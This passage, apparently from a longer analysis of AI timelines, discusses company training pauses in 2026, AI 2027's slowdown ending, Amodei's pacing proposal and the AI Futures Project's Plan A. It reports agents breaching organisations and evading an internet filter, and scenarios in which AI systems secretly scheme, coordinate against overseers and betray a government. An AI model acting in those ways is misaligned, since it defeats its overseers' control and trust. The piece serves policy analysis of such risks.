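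The comparison also combines the pace of AI progress in a fictional 2027 with the way people behaved in the real 2026. At the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic, 84 days contain about five and a half months of progress at the old pace. People who believed that years of progress were happening every month would presumably report incidents sooner, and AI systems could help them. Reporting is also only one part of a response, and the developer may have fixed the fault well before it told anyone. The 84 days are therefore evidence about how information reaches governments in ordinary conditions, not about how quickly a government would act in an emergency.

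Once officials do know, they usually need much longer than 84 days to respond. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to greet another tree. Amodei points out that in four years, the length of one American presidential term, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

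### The pauses of 2026

AI companies did stop some of their own work in 2026, which several of the scenarios treat as nearly impossible.

| Company | What it stopped | What came before | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 25 July | All training and use of the model behind the Hugging Face attack, and of models derived from it | The attack | No fixed end; each use needs its own approval |
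| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release | The attack | Two weeks |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | The attack | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | External cybersecurity tests and riskier training exercises | Its models' breaches of three organisations | Several weeks for the training exercises |
| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools | An agent's escape from internet restrictions | Until OpenAI is confident in new safeguards |

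In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing them well. The large run restarted on 28 August, and six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of hacking risk. The August dates come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026).

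Anthropic described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026). A month earlier it had disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). So Anthropic, too, took months to notice or disclose some of what its agents had done.

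The September pause was the broadest, but news reports differ on what triggered it. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026) traced it to 20 September, when an agent in training got past a filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the first account is right, OpenAI went from an incident to a company-wide pause in five days or less. In the summer, it had taken more than three weeks after the June alert to find out what its agents had done. The company also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permitted limits in tests. By November, though, its researchers were discussing another successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

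These pauses show that a company can stop valuable work for several weeks without a law or a treaty. But each pause came after agents had been caught, so they offer little protection against the patient AI that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. A pause of a few weeks also matters only if the interval is short or people use the time to fix something.

Amodei proposed a longer delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), calling for a slowdown to gain "an extra year or two". His three steps were independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies on how fast to go, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would match it. Evaluators could help people notice problems sooner, and might have questioned the June decision at OpenAI. They don't slow development by themselves,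 so the extra year or two depends on the other two steps, which no company can take alone.

The timing of the delay also matters. If companies slow down before they build human-level AI, the interval starts a year or two later but isn't any longer, although people could use the extra time to prepare. If they slow down afterwards, the interval gets longer. Aschenbrenner expected one year between AGI and superintelligence, so adding two years would triple it.

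### The slowdown ending of AI 2027

In AI 2027, two members' votes on a committee determine whether humanity survives. On the same evidence, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending, where humans go extinct, and 6–4 to slow down in the other ending, where they survive.

In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain first cuts off the shared memory that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its number of alignment experts fivefold. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past research, and the copies contradict one another because they can't agree on a story. OpenBrain now has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4.

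By January 2028 a successor roughly matches Agent-4 as it was the previous October, and superintelligence arrives in April, only four months later than in the race ending. The period from automated coding to superintelligence grows from nine months to thirteen. The extra four months are enough only because the researchers solve, in a few weeks, a problem that nobody has solved today. The technical staff still can't follow the final system's work, and some beg for more time.

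The story also depends on the American government acting very quickly. Within about a month of the vote, the President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of OpenBrain's five closest American competitors and sell OpenBrain most of their computing power. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%, which lets it regain the lead it gave up. AI 2027 makes this plausible by having the rival companies' leaders cooperate in return for a place in the project. Without their cooperation, a court case could have lasted longer than the rest of the story.

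In December 2027 China wants both countries to slow down, and China and the United States have already been developing ways to check on each other. They reach no agreement because neither wants to be seen to give in. China's leaders then trust an AI that is secretly working against them, and in July 2028 it offers to betray them in exchange for resources in space. China's leaders have probably passed their point of no return by then, although AI 2027 doesn't give a date for it. Americans keep control of their AI, but a committee of between ten and twenty executives and officials has authority over it. The AI 2027 summary calls this outcome a committee takeover, and AI 2027 warns readers that the ending is not a recommendation.

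It also assumes that Agent-4 lets people turn it off. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) explores a variant without that assumption. In this variant, OpenBrain has two American rivals only one month behind, instead of a Chinese rival two months behind, so any slowdown would use up OpenBrain's lead sooner.

### Plan A and the extra ten years

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, published the plan it would recommend. In *AI 2040*, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as plausible enough to aim for.

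Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the two governments do it:

1. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design and only a few factories can make.
2. They find the chips that already exist, using sales records and the fact that large data centres are hard to hide. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5%.
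3. They move the chips to licensed data centres that each side can inspect.
4. They set a limit on how capable AI may become, and raise it together.
5. In the mid-2030s they hold the limit at the level of the most brilliant people, and use AI of that kind, kept in guarded data centres, to work out how to make more capable systems safe.

The pause between AI that matches the best people and superintelligence would last about five years. In AI 2027's race ending, AI that matches the best human AI researchers becomes superintelligent in four months.

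Even in this plan, governments can't wait indefinitely. Alexander thinks the greatest danger of going too slowly is that the agreement collapses. The nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years, and although the arms control treaties between the United States and Russia lasted for decades, the last one expired in 2026. The AI Futures Project calculates that a side hiding the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than ten years to start an intelligence explosion with them. The deal can therefore be trusted for roughly ten years, or less if inspectors missed many more chips. Better algorithms would also let smaller computers train dangerous systems, which would eventually make inspection impossible. In *Executive summary*, hardlyworking1 gives similar reasons why the group rejects a permanent pause.

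Plan A ends with people deliberately and permanently giving up some control to AI. Around 2040, once they are very sure that the AI is safe, they give it the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, while elected leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Because the handover is permanent, it is also a point of no return. Whether it counts as disempowerment depends on whether people were right that the AI is safe.

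The plan's main weakness is what it assumes about governments. Alexander acknowledges that the American government makes only good decisions in it, while other countries behave as the group thinks they really would. One commenter on the announcement doubted that political leaders would accept by 2028 that AI policy and relations with China are a single problem. The commenter expected the government to be more tempted to take over the AI companies, which would be a simpler message for voters.

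| Response | What it needs | Time gained |
|---|---|---|
| Company pauses of 2026 | One company's decision | Weeks |
| AI 2027's slowdown ending | Two changed votes, then emergency powers over the leading companies | Four months |
| Amodei's proposal | Outside evaluators, then agreement among companies and countries | A year or two |
| Plan A | American and Chinese inspection of nearly all AI chips | Ten years |

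### Whether competition prevents a slowdown

The usual argument against slowing down is that rivals won't wait. OpenBrain's executives make this argument in AI 2027, where even a two-week pause would use up nearly a quarter of their two-month lead. If a rival's AI is just as likely to turn against its makers, slowing down alone might increase the danger by letting a less careful developer take the lead.

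One reply is that a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, as Kokotajlo argues in the interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox (2026). AI 2027 partly supports this, since its Chinese company relies on a stolen American model and stolen research ideas, and would have less to copy from a slower leader. But in the scenario's slowdown ending, the same company catches up in about two months. The argument is therefore stronger for a long slowdown, in which a follower would run out of things to copy, than for a short one.

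A joint slowdown avoids the problem if each side can check on the other. Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, argue that such checks don't require new technology, because the two governments could give auditors full access to the main AI companies. Alexander adds that China has a reason to agree, since it is behind and would gain from an enforced tie. The idea also has some support inside the industry. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the July statement on pacing automated research, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message.

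Competition is a good argument against one company or country slowing down for long, but a weaker argument against several slowing down together. Auditors would still have to decide what an unusual reading meant and persuade someone to act on it. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff faced the same kind of decision about their own company's agents. They did not have to worry about offending a foreign government, and they let the test continue.

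The inspection methods in Plan A would take another one or two years to develop. If the interval after human-level AI is only nine months, governments would have to start developing them before that interval begins. Auditors with full access could start sooner, but they too would need an agreement first. *How to pace the US frontier*, published by the AI Futures Project in August, makes tentative proposals for regulation that the United States could adopt without waiting for China.
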